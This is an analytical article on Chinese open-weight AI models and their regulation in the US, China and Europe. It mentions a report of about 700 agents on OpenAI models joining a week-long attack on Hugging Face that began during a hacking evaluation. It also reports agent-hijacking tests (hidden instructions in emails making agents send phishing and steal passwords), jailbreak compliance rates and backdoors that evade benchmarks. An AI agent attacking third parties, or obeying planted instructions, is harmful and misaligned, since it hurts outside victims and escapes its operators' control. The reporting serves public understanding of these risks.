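Ordinary customers have more reason to worry about agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents running on the most secure of three DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in CAISI's simulation. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of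 openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM 5.2 did much better the following summer. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When software developed attacks specifically for each model, GLM 5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. Just Security's claim that Chinese models' safeguards are "consistently weak" is therefore out of date on this point.

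However, NIST's list of CAISI's work includes DeepSeek's V4 Pro, K3 and two GLM models, but not V4 Flash, V4.1 Flash or Step 3.7 Flash, which have processed far more tokens on the gateways. These smaller models are probably worse at hacking, but how easily attackers can hijack them matters a great deal because agents now send most of OpenRouter's tokens.

### Political slant

Chinese models also tend to repeat their government's positions, especially in Chinese. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and its answers in English matched 7%. Just Security writes that this alignment increases with every new Chinese model. CAISI's result doesn't fit that claim well, since K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model.

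The slant matters more in a search engine or a history lesson than in a coding agent, but it may affect code too. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the party considers sensitive. R1 is now an old model, and the same test on V4.1 Flash would be more useful.

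CAISI isn't a neutral party. Its announcement of the 2025 results quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its GLM 5.2 report also includes results that favour the Chinese model, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on the weights.

### Does openness make up for the loss of control?

More than 200 companies and organisations argued in July that openness may itself make AI safer. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. But it says that outsiders can examine open models and fix their weaknesses, and that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a few suppliers. The signatories include Vercel, Fireworks and Together AI, which all earn money from open-weight models.

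CAISI's work supports the point about inspection. It could test GLM 5.2 without asking Z.ai, but it ran only a selection of tests on K3, whose weights weren't out yet. But War on the Rocks explains that a model with a hidden backdoor may behave normally until it receives a very specific input, so it can pass the usual safety benchmarks. Testers who have the weights won't necessarily know which input to try.

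Closed models can be unsafe too. Fortune reports that around 700 agents using OpenAI's models took part in a week-long attack on Hugging Face, which began during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI could at least change or withdraw its models afterwards.

The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies in a statement for the company that wider access could just as easily help attackers more. In biology, he says, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence takes years. His argument is weaker for software, where a company can often fix a flaw within days. Neither side offers much evidence, and Anthropic competes with open-weight models.

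Open weights reduce dependence on any single host or American lab. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that US restrictions on access to advanced American models made businesses more interested in open ones. But many of these businesses now depend instead on new releases from Chinese labs, above all DeepSeek.

### Chinese servers and Chinese weights

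The risk to a company's data from using a Chinese model depends heavily on who hosts it. If the company sends requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek, which is subject to Chinese law, receives the text. If it runs DeepSeek's weights on an American or European host, DeepSeek receives nothing. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers.

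Much of the traffic behind the headline figures may have gone to the Chinese labs' own services, since Vercel's open-weight count apparently included only traffic to those services until at least July. Customers who chose open weights to keep their data away from China would need to check which host their gateway uses.

A model run by an American host can still have ties to the lab that made it. Large hosts of K3 need an agreement with Moonshot, and Fortune reports that Moonshot has discussed one with Microsoft, Amazon and Google that would give Moonshot up to 30% of the revenue. The companies had not yet agreed on access to data or audits of token use. Changing hosts also doesn't reduce a model's political slant or its vulnerability to hijacking, because both come from the weights.

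Chinese authorities have similar worries about American models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance.

### Why the United States didn't ban Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July set off the debate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both labs warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saw the warnings as an attempt to have the government remove the labs' competitors. But OpenAI signed the industry letter two days later, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

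The administration tried to treat open weights and theft as separate issues. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials support open models but accuse Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says officials also considered a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese labs. They dropped these plans "for now" after the technology industry protested, and turned to making American models more competitive.

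Adding Chinese labs to the blacklist, known as the Entity List, might have changed less than people expected. Axios reported that it would effectively cut off American access to the labs' models. But Z.ai is already on the list under its older name, Zhipu, and American gateways still sell its GLM models. The list restricts exports to Z.ai, which doesn't obviously stop anyone from downloading its files.

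In August the White House also left open-weight models out of its new programme of voluntary safety tests. *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (Fung, 2026) reports that this applies to Chinese models too. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering adding open-weight models later. So American closed models, which their developers can still correct after release, face more testing under this programme than open-weight models, which nobody can recall. CAISI still assesses some Chinese models separately.

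Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban models from a list of Chinese labs, and models substantially derived from them, at the Defense Department. The ban on derived models could affect American products such as Harvey's legal model, which Harvey trained on top of K3. The labs that Zhou lists don't include StepFun, whose model ranked second on Vercel's gateway in August. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

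The latest idea is to make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November, says that officials have discussed this. The United States had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

### Would restrictions work?

The best argument for restrictions is that waiting makes the problem harder to solve. Just Security points out that a start-up's code may later end up with a defence contractor, so nobody can reliably keep ordinary and sensitive uses apart. It proposes testing Chinese models publicly and restricting those that fail. The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky is a precedent for acting before any harm occurs. The department imposed the ban, regardless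 of how well the software worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services.

Amodei makes the best argument against a ban on business use. People planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American companies, so a ban would protect labs like Anthropic from competition without taking the weights away from attackers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, and compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

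These arguments mostly concern different risks. Rules for American companies could make them less dependent on Chinese labs and less exposed to hijacking, but could do very little to stop a criminal who already has the model file. Restrictions are therefore easier to justify for defence systems than for a shop's help page running on an American host.

Safety testing could cover more of the risks. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring every model, Chinese or not, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies can sell access to it. Hosts would have to comply, so the rule would cover nearly all gateway traffic. It wouldn't cover private copies unless the testing happened before release, which is why Amodei argues that China would have to take part. Tech Policy Press notes that China already reviews models'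 content before release and could easily adapt that system to safety.

### The rules in China and Europe

China could also restrict its own models. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The controls would therefore not cover weights that have already been released, but a lab might need a licence to release a new model. That would give Beijing a way to slow the supply of models that gateway customers rely on.

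The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

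Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use. K3 uses 104 billion parameters, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. V4 Flash uses 13 billion and would need about 128 trillion, so K3 is probably above the threshold and V4 Flash is probably below it. K3's licence may disqualify it from the exemption anyway, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. The exemption would then mainly help the cheap models that process the most tokens, while the models with the most dangerous abilities would face the full rules.

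### Are there alternatives to Chinese models?

US officials want American companies to release more open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants other countries to adopt them too.

Several open-weight models from outside China now exist. Reflection AI released Beam in October, a model with 501 billion parameters that uses 23 billion per token. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 the same month. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, offers Inkling. Amazon released Ergo in December and presented it as an alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed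 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

Few customers have switched so far. Fortune wrote in August that recent American releases, including those from Thinking Machines and Meta, hadn't generally matched K3's size or its appeal to developers. In its first week, Ergo processed about 1% as many tokens as all of OpenRouter did in one week of late November. If these models catch on, Western companies could keep the low prices and the choice of hosts while depending less on China. Misuse would still be as hard to stop, because Amazon can't recall Ergo's weights, just as Moonshot can't recall K3's.
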